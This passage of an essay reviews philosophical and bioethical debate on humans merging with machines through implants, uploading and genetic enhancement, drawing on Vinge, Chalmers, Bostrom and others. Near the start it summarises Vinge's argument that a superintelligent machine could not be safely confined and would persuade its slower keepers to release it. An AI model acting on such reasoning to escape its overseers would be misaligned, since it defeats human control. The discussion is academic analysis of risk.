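Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, considered joining with machines as a way for people to reach superhuman intelligence before machines did, whereas Moravec had treated it as a way to catch up with them. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it were created before 2005 or after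 2030.

He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail beyond it. He took the mechanism from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could therefore design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

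Vinge saw several ways to reach superhuman intelligence. A computer might "wake up", or a large network and its users might do so together. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the brain directly. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for the network and interface routes, in which people remain part of the system.

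He did not think anyone could avoid the choice by halting advances in automation, because their economic, military and even artistic advantages are so great that a country banning them would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also doubted that a machine could be safely confined. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that led to release. He thought safety rules inside the machine's mind would also fail, since rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine. But people could still influence the initial conditions, and amplification was one way to do that.

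Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a separate machine mind. Builders of a machine mind would first have to find out what human intelligence is and then build all of it. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people, so an engineer would only have to add to a mind that works. Vinge also offered a biological precedent, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, but he admitted that this was conjecture.

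Much of what he counted as amplification required no surgery. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, programs that combine an artist's taste with a machine's graphics, and decision aids that users guide as well as consult. He also wanted people to have access to computers away from their desks. He wrote that the Internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

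Direct links to the brain came last, and his estimates of their difficulty vary enormously:

- A link carrying 100 bits per second might be feasible and would greatly help stroke victims. Because people learn so flexibly, the electrodes might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons.
- A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.
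- A fast connection *in addition to* the existing senses would be "vastly more intractable". Putting a grid of receivers into a finished brain would not work, so Vinge suggested installing it while the brain was still forming, beginning with animal embryos.

If he was right about the last case, adults already alive could never have the connection that would amplify them most. It might one day serve their descendants, but it could not protect the adults from displacement. The argument that evolution has done the hard part is therefore much more persuasive for computers that people use than for computers wired into them, because people evolved eyes and hands but no ready-made connection for a computer.

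Even outside the body, an advantage from amplification can be temporary. In 1998 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match of the kind Vinge had proposed, with a computer program assisting each player. For some years a good team of human and program could beat a program playing alone. The programs then improved until a human partner had little to contribute. Chess is a narrow test, but it shows how amplification can fail even when no one's tools get worse. Vinge still listed amplification among the possible paths in his notes for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005).

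### The dangers Vinge found in it

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building a separate machine mind. By the end of his discussion, he was sure only that people should consider amplification and that it might give them more options.

An informal reviewer pointed out to Vinge that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Another danger is that the process would amplify people's tendency, evolved over millions of years, to treat competition as deadly. Vinge thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

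The philosopher David Chalmers later took a more hopeful view of the same fact. He expected enhanced humans to keep roughly the basic values of the people they came from, including their familiar imperfections. That familiarity is some advantage, since a designer could give an artificial mind goals no human has ever had. But laws and rivals restrain ambitious people partly because nobody is vastly cleverer than everyone else, and amplification would change that. A better reply to Vinge's worry would be to amplify many people at about the same pace, but Vinge gives no method for this, and the competition he describes makes it unlikely.

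Vinge also doubted that the self would survive in a recognisable form. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would resemble a repeating tape loop, so an immortal mind would have to grow. He asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the mind it had once been. Fast communication would disturb the self even sooner, because people might copy and merge pieces of their egos, or enlarge and shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. Vinge answered his own worry by saying that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. But their survival does not settle whether any particular person has survived, and the same is true of the shared memories in Bernal's compound mind.

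In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors. Those who declined would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". This resembles Bernal's description of rulers who kept the masses docile under an appearance of freedom, yet Vinge counts it among his most extravagant hopes. Even in his ideal case, then, people who join with machines keep their standing, while the others depend on their kindness.

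### Joy's reply

Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a hotel bar in 1998, he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil then gave him part of a forthcoming book that promised near immortality by this means, which made Joy more uneasy. If people download themselves into their technology, Joy asked, what are the chances "that we will thereafter be ourselves or even human?" He thought it far more likely that a robot's existence would be unlike anything people understand as human. He also rejected the image in Moravec's title, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

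Joy's question combines the objection from identity with the objection from human nature. Moravec's patient might remain the same person but become inhuman, or might die and be replaced by a perfectly humane copy. Joy doesn't argue for either conclusion in any detail. He draws on his career trying to make software reliable, which taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design. This experience supports a more practical fear that the transfer would contain errors. Errors in a copied mind could be unusually hard to find, because the main evidence would be the damaged copy's own account of itself.

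Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a company that built supercomputers. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may well be right, but people also get used to great losses, so their acceptance wouldn't show that the changes were good. And if the transfer killed them, the people who got used to the result would not be the ones who had gone through it.

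A stronger reply to Joy is that he compares the altered person with people as they are now, but the real alternative might be displacement by machines. Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Sotala and Yampolskiy reject this as unworkable for AGI, because they know of no comparable general-purpose technology that humanity has given up for good. They regard regulation more favourably, chiefly because an arms race would be so bad. Much of the case for merging therefore depends on a political judgement about whether governments can slow or prevent the development of such machines. Vinge had argued that they could not, because competition would defeat any ban.

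### Chalmers's four options

In 2010 Chalmers tried to put these arguments into a form that academic philosophers could examine. He restates the first stage in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries. There he distinguishes human-level AI, AI above the human level, and AI as far beyond the cleverest humans as they are beyond a mouse. He argues that each will lead to the next unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build successors. His timetable is much longer than Vinge's, with human-level AI arriving within centuries and each later stage within decades of the one before. By his count, about four of the commentaries wholeheartedly endorsed the forecast and about seven wholeheartedly rejected it.

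Suppose that the forecast is right. Chalmers thinks humans then have four options:

- Extinction, in which no humans remain.
- Isolation, in which humans and superintelligent systems have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority, in which both share a world and humans are the lesser party.
- Integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, through enhancement of the brain or by uploading followed by enhancement.

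He prefers integration. Advocates of merging often need a stronger claim, that integration is the *only* acceptable outcome, and the argument for that claim runs as follows:

1. Machines far more intelligent than present-day humans will exist.
2. Humans will then be extinct, isolated from the machines, inferior to them in a shared world, or integrated with them.
3. Extinction is unacceptable.
4. Isolation is unacceptable, because it cuts people off from progress elsewhere.
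5. Inferiority is unacceptable, even if the machines are well disposed towards people. *(This premise excludes machines that are more capable but benevolent.)*
6. Integration is possible, and the people who choose it survive with most of what they value.
7. Therefore integration is the only acceptable option.

Chalmers does not defend premise 5 in this form. He suspects that inferiority to the machines would be unworkable because they would think so much faster, and that it would diminish the significance of human lives. But he allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, and he claims only that being their peers would be much better. Inferiority could still be acceptable even if that is true.

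The point about speed isn't decisive, because designers could make fast systems wait for slower people. The point about significance is harder to dismiss. Some achievements would keep their value, as sprinting has even though cars are faster. But a medical researcher who wants to cure a disease cares about the cure, and a machine might find it much sooner than she could. Her patients would benefit, but she would lose work that mattered to her. That is a real loss, though only someone with a very strong view of the value of work would call such a world unacceptable.

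Another reason to fear inferiority is that the machines' goodwill might not last. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that law could protect humans much as it protects pensioners, whose property younger people do not seize. They reply with the example of British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Engines had made the horses' labour worth less than their feed. A population without power or economic use depends on the values of those who have both for its survival.

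That supports caution about the machines' values, but it makes merging an odd remedy. If designers can make machines reliably benevolent, people can be safe without merging, and the only reasons left to merge are to matter more or achieve more. If designers can't, merging protects people only if it is completed before dangerous machines appear or makes the merged strong enough to restrain those machines. Chalmers notes that enhancement might come after the first superhuman AI, perhaps because its designers had made it value human enhancement. In that case, the designers would already have solved the problem that merging was supposed to guard against.

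Premise 2 also assumes that humanity would choose together. Some people would integrate, but others would refuse or be unable to pay, and they would be inferior to both the machines and their former equals. Anyone who finds inferiority unacceptable has to explain what should happen to these people. The only answers seem to be integrating them against their will or accepting that inferiority can be tolerable.

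Joy's question applies to premise 6. Chalmers expects that people who want to match the machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either at once or by gradually replacing the brain's parts. Integration in his sense therefore goes well beyond an implant, and a person could accept an implant while doubting that anyone would survive the loss of the biological core.

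### The bird and the airliner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, argued in 2008 that starting with a human being does not make the job easier. In his comparison, as relayed by Sotala and Yampolskiy, it is far easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy throughout. He added that the airliner, once built, might upgrade the bird, meaning that AI would come first and then help to enhance humans.

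Vinge had started from the same fact, that people already have a working intelligence, and reached the opposite conclusion. He saw it as a head start, whereas in the bird analogy a working system is hard to alter because every intermediate version has to work too. The disagreement depends partly on how much improvement anyone wants. Giving a bird a map is easy, and notebooks and search engines have improved human thinking in roughly that way. But if AI becomes vastly more capable than people, keeping up with it would be more like turning the bird into an airliner.

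Sotala and Yampolskiy counter that someone who knows no architecture but wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design their own. Likewise, copying a brain could be easier than understanding it, so uploading might arrive before AGI. This argument doesn't support brain implants, however, because an implant modifies a living person's brain instead of copying it.

Engineers built capable AI systems by training large networks on data, without a full theory of intelligence or a copy of any brain. This fits the order of events Yudkowsky expected better than it fits his picture of designers who first master the principles.

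### Bostrom's objections to brain implants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom examined implants as one of several possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence, but he thought them an unlikely one.

He begins with the risks of surgery. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and they can move out of place. Brain stimulators have dramatically improved movement in some people with Parkinson's disease, but patients who received them in one study did worse than others on measures such as verbal fluency and memory. A severely disabled person may sensibly accept these risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify them.

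An advocate of merging can answer that surgeons will make the operation safer, and that displacement by AI would be worse than most complications. Someone who expected displacement might accept surgical risks that would be unreasonable to take for faster typing. But this answer works only if the implant makes displacement less likely, and a device that speeds up its owner's messages hardly does so, which leads to Bostrom's next objection.

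Healthy people, he argues, can get most of the same benefits by using their eyes, ears and hands with a computer outside the body. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and the visual cortex is extremely good at interpreting them. Sending more data would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up nearly the whole brain. Such an upgrade would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and its makers would have no need to implant it in a person.

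An obvious reply to Bostrom is that people take in information much faster than they can send it out, an imbalance on which Elon Musk later based his case for Neuralink. Bostrom had partly anticipated this, arguing that an implant that picked up silent speech would give a healthy person roughly what a microphone and speech recognition already provide. A better reply is that an implant might help the brain process information rather than only transmit it. Bostrom acknowledges an experiment in which a device improved rats' performance on a simple memory task. If such a device ever worked in healthy people, his comparison with eyes and keyboards would be much weaker, though improving rats' performance on one task is far from producing an intelligence that could keep up with AI.

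Bostrom's remaining objection is that thoughts are hard to translate between brains, or between a brain and a computer. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, spread across large and overlapping groups of neurons. One person's neurons for "justice" do not correspond neatly to another's. People get around this by putting their thoughts into language. A device that replaced language would have to find, in real time, the pattern in one brain that means the same as a pattern in another. Bostrom thought that building one would probably be as hard as building human-level AI, and that the knowledge it required would help people build such an AI.

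The most promising reply is that nobody has to write the translation by hand. A learning program can find regularities that its designers don't understand, and the brain can adapt to the program, as Vinge had suspected when he relied on human flexibility to make up for imprecise electrodes. Modern decoders of intended movement work in much this way. Moving a cursor is far simpler than conveying a concept, so their success supports the method without showing that it will extend to thoughts. Even if it does, Bostrom would still have an important point, because a program able to translate thoughts between minds would itself be a formidable AI, and people hoping to merge with machines as a defence would be depending on the kind of machine they wanted to be ready for.

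### Sotala and Yampolskiy's assessment

Sotala and Yampolskiy, who wrote their survey before Bostrom's book appeared, judged the general idea more favourably. They include merging with machines among the approaches they consider most promising in the medium term. They reason that gains in machine capability would not, in principle, be a problem if humans could improve to the same level. But they favour uploading over other ways of merging, so their endorsement gives little support to implants. In a partly biological brain, they write, the slow biological part would hold back the rest, while an uploaded mind could take full advantage of faster hardware.

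They also report an objection to implants from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. As the electronics in a brain-computer hybrid improved, the brain would contribute so little that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Suppose, for illustration, that brain and computer contribute equally at first, and the computer's contribution doubles every two years while the brain's stays the same. After twenty years the computer contributes 1,024 times as much as the brain, whose share of the total has fallen to about a tenth of one per cent. Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, made a similar argument and thought the connection would keep people level with AI for only another couple of decades.

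They reply that the result depends on how engineers extend the brain. An addition that has the brain's basic architecture and grows together with it might leave a person roughly human, with the same values. Attaching a program quite unlike a brain could change how the original brain worked and produce what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values". The brain's share of the total computation may also be a poor measure of its control, since a captain controls a ship that weighs far more than he does. But the captain is in charge only because the ship responds to the helm. Advocates of merging therefore have to show that a much more capable electronic part would keep responding to the brain, which is the problem of controlling AI within a single person.

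Competition could alter people's values even if the technology did not. Hanson expected employers to copy uploaded workers who were good at their jobs, so that minds untroubled by copying and deletion would become the most common. Bostrom had speculated that people might hand over one skill after another to non-conscious modules until they experienced nothing, and that those who did so would outcompete those who refused. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that values have always changed between generations and that much of this change might be harmless. But they note that losing nearly everything people value would be a catastrophe, and they don't claim that losing experience altogether would be harmless.

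Their most practical suggestion is to use uploading to gain time. If uploading came first, an uploaded research team could run much faster and work on safe AI while little time passed for everyone else. They recognise that such a team might wield tremendous power and would have to be extremely trustworthy. The team resembles Vinge's elite, except that its members would have a specific task and, ideally, somebody would have selected them for it.

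They argue that it may not matter much for this purpose whether an upload is the same person as the original, or even whether it is conscious, because a population of uploads working to protect humanity from AGI would be useful either way. Joy's question therefore doesn't affect the assessment of risk, as long as most people stay as they are and the uploads work on their behalf. If everyone uploads, the question matters again, because the uploads may then have nobody left to protect.

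## From 2001: the dispute over human nature and dignity

Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge expected competition with machines to force changes on human beings, so they spent little time on whether a society should permit such changes. From 2001 several philosophers and lawyers argued that it should not, or only within narrow limits. They were thinking mainly of genetic changes. Scientists had announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and it seemed that parents might soon choose their children's traits. Writers have since used the same arguments against altering the body by other means, but not all of them apply to brain implants. An adult can consent to an implant and usually have it removed, but a child can do neither with the genes her parents choose.

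### Being designed by someone else

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out his objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. To live as a free and equal person, someone must be able to see herself as the author of her own life.
2. She can do so only if the body she began with was not part of another person's plan.
3. Parents who enhance their child's genes make her body part of their plan, and she can neither answer them nor undo it.
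4. Therefore such parents weaken her standing as the author of her life and as the equal of the people who designed her.

Habermas distinguishes genetic changes chosen by parents from the plans they already impose on their children, such as piano lessons. He argues that a girl who comes to resent the piano can argue with her parents and stop playing, but she can't reject a genetic change in the same way. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because doctors can fairly presume that the future person would agree.

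Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that the girl would have as much choice over her life as if she had received the same genes by chance. She might have more, since good health and wide talents open up more lives than they close off. He also notes that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, a prediction that proved entirely false. He argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it because a young violinist might one day feel that her parents had programmed her.

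These replies work well against predictions about how designed children will feel, and Habermas says only that harm "cannot" be ruled out. They are less effective against his claim about equality, because a relationship can be unequal even when the weaker party is content. Bostrom partly answers this claim in his reply to a similar worry from Hans Jonas. He argues that later generations will probably have better technology than their parents, so they could reverse their parents' choices. They would, however, already have grown up with the effects of those choices.

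When an adult chooses an implant for herself, the third premise is false because the plan is her own, so Habermas's argument gives her no reason to refuse it. But the argument applies fully to the kind of implant that might amplify people most, a fast extra link between brain and computer. In Vinge's view, engineers would have to install this link before birth, while the brain was still forming. The recipient could not consent, and a surgeon could hardly remove the link from a brain that had grown around it.

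### Equal rights and a shared essence

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, was more worried about politics than about families. Liberal democracies give the same basic rights to clever and slow people, and to strong and weak ones. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he asked what they all have in common that could justify this. He called the answer Factor X, meaning whatever is left of a person after one sets aside class, colour, sex, talent and every other accidental feature. His argument is roughly this:

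1. Equal rights have a justification only if all human beings share an essential quality, Factor X.
2. Factor X is the whole typical combination of human faculties, including reason, language, moral choice and emotion, and it depends on the genes of the species.
3. Biotechnology could change this combination in some people and leave others as they are.
4. Equal rights would then lose their justification.
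5. Therefore states should protect the combination against attempts to modify it.

The second premise raises a problem because newborn babies lack several of these faculties but still have rights. If they have rights because they belong to the human species, an enhanced child of human parents seems to belong to it as well. If rights depend on having the faculties, or being on the way to having them, a posthuman with all of them and a few more would also qualify. Fukuyama needs an account of rights that includes the baby and excludes the posthuman, which is hard to find.

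Bostrom separates two meanings of "dignity". It can mean moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or a special excellence that some people have more of than others. He thinks posthumans could have both. He accuses Fukuyama of assuming that giving moral status to some beings must take it away from others. Bostrom replies that Western societies have extended full status to women, men without property and people who are not white without reducing anyone else's, and could do the same for posthumans.

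This answers the fear that recognising posthumans would deprive others of their standing. But Fukuyama's readers may be more afraid that posthumans will stop recognising ordinary people, and the historical examples offer less reassurance about this because they all concern people of broadly similar abilities. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan gives a better answer in a 2009 paper on moral status and enhancement. He suggests that status works like a threshold, which people either reach or don't. A professor of logic, for example, has no stronger right against torture than someone who struggles with long division. If that is correct, a posthuman who looked down on ordinary people would be making a moral mistake, though knowing this would do little to reassure them.

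The dispute about excellence mostly involves Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. Citing Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, Kass warned that mastery over human nature would turn man into "a contented cow". Bostrom answers that Huxley's characters are the opposite of enhanced, since their bodies and lifespans are ordinary and their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. He thinks posthumans might reach a higher moral excellence than anyone alive today. Bostrom later drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that he ignored many passages in which Kolnai warns against such a world. If so, Bostrom can't cite Kolnai in support of his view, but Kolnai could still be wrong.

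Buchanan objects more generally that human nature cannot settle what people should change. In *Human Nature and Enhancement*, also from 2009, he points out that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones. People are naturally capable of both sympathy and hatred of outsiders, so the fact that a trait is natural does not show whether it is worth keeping. People do judge which traits are worth keeping, and they could not do so if human nature were their only standard.

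Fukuyama replied to this kind of argument in a 2004 essay for *Foreign Policy*, claiming that good traits depend on bad ones, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. That may be true of jealousy and love, but someone would have to show a similar dependence for each trait that anyone proposed to change. For example, it isn't obvious what good trait people would lose if they became better at remembering names.

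An implant that moves a cursor does not change the wearer's genes or faculties, so Paul, the first British recipient of a Neuralink device, still has Factor X. Fukuyama's worry about equal rights still applies only as a political concern. Large gaps in ability might make citizens less willing to treat one another as equals, and they would hardly care whether genes or electronics had produced the gaps.

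### Mastery and what people are given

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thought that appeals to the child's autonomy missed the point, since no child chooses her own genes anyway. He was concerned with the attitude of the people who do the choosing. *The Case against Perfection*, an essay of 2004 that became a book in 2007, makes an argument of this kind:

1. People who regard talents and children as gifts, and only partly as their own doing, find it easier to be humble and to share with the less fortunate.
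2. Enhancement expresses a drive to master what is given, and each success strengthens the drive.
3. As the drive to mastery grows, people lose their appreciation of what is given.
4. Therefore enhancement damages humility and solidarity, even when it is safe and nobody's rights suffer.

Sandel compares solidarity to insurance. Healthy people share the costs of illness with sick people partly because nobody knows who will fall ill next. If people could choose their own traits, the successful would have less reason to credit luck for their success, and the unsuccessful would have to answer for traits that had once been bad luck.

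Kass, like Sandel, urged respect for the gift of human nature. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and gives malaria and dementia as examples. This is a weak objection to Sandel, who supports curing diseases. Ordinary ambition is a bigger problem for him, because parents who hire tutors and coaches are also trying to master their children's gifts. Sandel agrees, and criticises them for it. His position is consistent, but it makes enhancement one example of a much wider fault, so he would need a further reason to single it out for a ban.

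Of the four arguments, Sandel's applies best to implants. Consent doesn't answer it, because he objects to what the habit of choosing does to a whole society. Being able to remove the device may even make the problem worse. Suppose a translator gets an implant that lets her work twice as fast, and her colleague declines one. Their employer used to attribute the colleague's slower pace to nature, but can now blame her refusal. If she tries the implant and has it removed, she looks even more stubborn. Sandel gives little evidence that people would become less sympathetic in this way, and a law could forbid employers to ask about implants. Still, the colleague would have a complaint even if everyone involved had consented freely.

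### War between humans and posthumans

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, argue from the danger to the species. All three worked on law and bioethics in the United States. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Cloning and inheritable genetic changes could produce a new species or subspecies of human.
2. Its members would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans might try to kill them first.
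3. No scientist or company has the right to impose such a risk on everyone. Only a body that represents everybody could decide to take it.
4. Therefore an international treaty should ban these techniques, and anyone who wants to use them should have to get the law changed.

They also drafted the treaty, the "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". It would require states to make it a crime to begin a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos or reproductive cells deliberately altered in an inheritable way. No country could sign with reservations. The drafters conceded that cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile, but saw no such need in the foreseeable future.

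A narrower proposal, for a treaty against human cloning, came before a committee of the United Nations General Assembly in November 2003. The committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). National laws have gone further. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) reports that more than 50 nations prohibit inheritable changes to the human genome, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty. The draft treaty's bans would not have covered implants. An agency that reviews a brain implant assesses whether it is safe and works for the patient, and has no particular reason to consider how it might affect the species.

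Bostrom thinks the predicted war is unlikely. Modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and laws stop them from enslaving one another. The tallest ninety per cent of the population could in principle join together to kill the shortest tenth, but they don't. He also expects enhanced people to form a continuum that overlaps with everyone else, rather than a separate camp that could fight the unenhanced.

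Tall people don't gang up on short people partly because they have no common purpose and no great advantage over them. People whose brains had fast links to the same computers might have both. Bostrom allows for something like this. He writes that anyone planning to create or become a being so capable that a small group of its kind could take over the planet would have a duty to make sure that it had humane inclinations. In 2005 he set this case aside as science fiction, at least for the near future. His reassurance therefore covers modest enhancements, but implants meant as a defence against superhuman AI would have to be far more powerful.

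Implants change the second premise in one respect. Children do not inherit them, so the altered and unaltered would not become separate species. A person could also move from one group to the other by having an operation, which would give the groups less reason to fear each other. But the prediction by Annas et al. depends on a gap in power, which could open without a new species. J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that surgically altered people would reduce the numbers of the unaltered.

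### Would less be better?

Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that many of these forecasts of harm may stem partly from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one, and they propose a way to check for it. Their evidence includes a study of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers used to a very reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it, while 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3% wanted to keep their less reliable service, while 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

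One can apply the test to an implant that doubles working memory, which holds information while people use it, such as when they multiply two numbers mentally. A typical adult can hold about four unrelated items in working memory.

1. Fix the assumptions. The implant is safe and affordable, and the only question is whether its long-term results would be good.
2. Consider an increase. The critic says that people who could hold eight items would be worse off overall, perhaps because they would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons.
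3. Consider a decrease. Almost everyone, including the critic, would reject a safe device that cut the store to two items.
4. Ask for an explanation. The critic must say why four is better than both two and eight, since it would be quite a coincidence if people happened to have the best amount already.
5. Judge the explanation. If it is a good one, the objection stands. If the critic has none, there is reason to suspect bias.

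The critic might say that evolution has already found the best amount of working memory. Bostrom and Ord answer that evolution worked under limits that no longer matter much. A larger brain needed more food, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. A battery-powered implant avoids both limits. A stronger objection is that a small working memory helps young children learn language by making them start with short pieces, as some psychologists have suggested. That would be a reason not to give the implant to children, but it would not apply to adults.

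The critic might also object that the change would be burdensome, since schools would need new courses and people would need harder games. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would bear such burdens once and enjoy the benefits permanently. That reply is fair for genes. But electronics wear out and become obsolete, so the owner of an implant could face several operations in a lifetime, which would have to be weighed against the benefits.

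Bostrom and Ord respond to the objection that the results are too uncertain by pointing out that surprises can be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen music or literature. Uncertainty favours leaving things alone only when the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. Bostrom and Ord also consider the worry that a very large enhancement would replace a person with someone else. They reply that children change enormously as they grow, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them.

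Doubling is a harder case for the test, though. Bostrom and Ord admit in a note that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let *w* be the number of items a person can hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of the results is *V*(*w*) = −(*w* − 5)², so that the best number is five. Four items then score −1, while two and eight both score −9. A critic could correctly reject both halving and doubling from four, without any bias, even though four is not the best number. An increase to 4.5 would be an improvement, scoring −0.25. The test is therefore a much stronger challenge to someone who opposes every increase than to someone who opposes doubling.

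Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test, aimed especially at worries about the burdens of changing and about becoming someone else. In it, poison in the water supply damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than they originally were. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But the outcome is the same as if healthy people had taken the therapy to begin with, so it is hard to see why anyone should object to that. The story is less effective with implants, because people could return to the old level by switching them off instead of adding poison. They would still need a reason to do so, but the choice would not look ridiculous.

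The test also covers only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord allow that some alterations might be wrong for other reasons. It therefore does not answer Habermas's claim that designing a person is unfair to her. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in even fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way for critics to provide the explanation it requires.

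### Notebooks and implants

Andy Clark, a British philosopher of mind, doubts that there was ever an unaltered human being to protect. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) he argues that people have always built tools into their thinking. Someone who multiplies large numbers on paper works out the answer by writing down intermediate figures, and most people could not do it without the paper. Pencil and paper have already enlarged working memory, so a critic of memory implants has to explain why an implant is worse.

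Clark had explored the idea with David Chalmers in a 1998 paper about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it says.

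In most respects an implant differs from Otto's notebook only in degree. It could be quicker and harder to lose. Removing it requires surgery, but Otto would also suffer badly if someone took his notebook away. Being inside the skull makes little difference in itself. Paul's implant sends commands to a computer, but he has to look at the screen to see the result, just as he would have to look at the page when writing with a pen.

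A device that put information directly into the brain does seem different in kind from a notebook. If somebody forged an entry in Otto's notebook to give a false address for the museum, he might notice the strange handwriting or wonder why the museum had moved. With an implant, he could experience the false address as a memory. He would then lose the chance to examine the information before believing it, which he would still have with any notebook, however fast.

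Clark could reply that ordinary memories are often false and carry no warning either. But other people can interfere with ordinary memory only through the senses, by what they say and show. The important question is therefore whether a device's owner perceives what it delivers or just finds himself thinking it. Some implants work the first way and others the second. A designer might even change an implant from the second kind to the first by giving its information a distinctive feel, so that the owner knew where it came from.

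### Values that would not survive the change

Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher, accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which he defines in *Humanity's End* (2010) as raising important abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. His argument depends on a kind of relativism, in which an experience can be valuable for members of one species but not for those of another. Radical enhancement, he argues, would take away much of what is valuable for humans, so it is bad for the human being who undergoes it, even if the resulting posthuman is delighted.

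A woman who loves spending long evenings talking with her children might expect to find them unbearably slow if her mind were vastly faster. After the enhancement, she might be glad of the change and pity her former self. On Agar's view, her later approval doesn't settle whether the change was good for her, because the enhancement altered the values she uses to judge it. People reason the same way about drugs. If a drug made everyone who took it glad they had, that would not show it was good for them.

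Bostrom and Ord's comparison with growing up is the natural reply. A grown man no longer wants the toys he loved at six, and he is not worse off for that. But the first person to become posthuman would have nobody to ask about that life, while a child can learn something about adult life from the adults around him.

The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay against turning people into machines, makes this ignorance its main theme. It argues that a lemur could not have imagined a good human life, and would react with fear and confusion if moved into the human world. People who entered a world of posthuman machines might do the same, and anything they now say in its favour only projects human tastes onto beings who may not share them. Bostrom and Ord drew a hopeful moral from a very similar story, that of the *Australopithecus* tribe. Both stories show that human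 beings are poor judges of posthuman life, but not whether that life would be good. Agar's argument has the advantage of not depending on the answer, because it relies on the loss of things that people already have and value. It is therefore strong for the woman with the children, but weak for someone who is dying and has little left to lose.

Agar's argument concerns how far an ability rises, so it applies to implants as much as to genes. Being able to remove an implant helps less than one might expect, because the woman deciding whether to keep hers is already enhanced and may not want to go back to those slow evenings. A device that switched itself off after a month would at least let her compare the two lives with her old values in place. Agar's objection doesn't apply to Paul, whose ability to control a cursor is far below Agar's limit, and the memory implant is perhaps a borderline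 case. Keeping up with superhuman AI, however, would require the kind of enhancement that Agar rejects.

### The objections in 2025 and 2026

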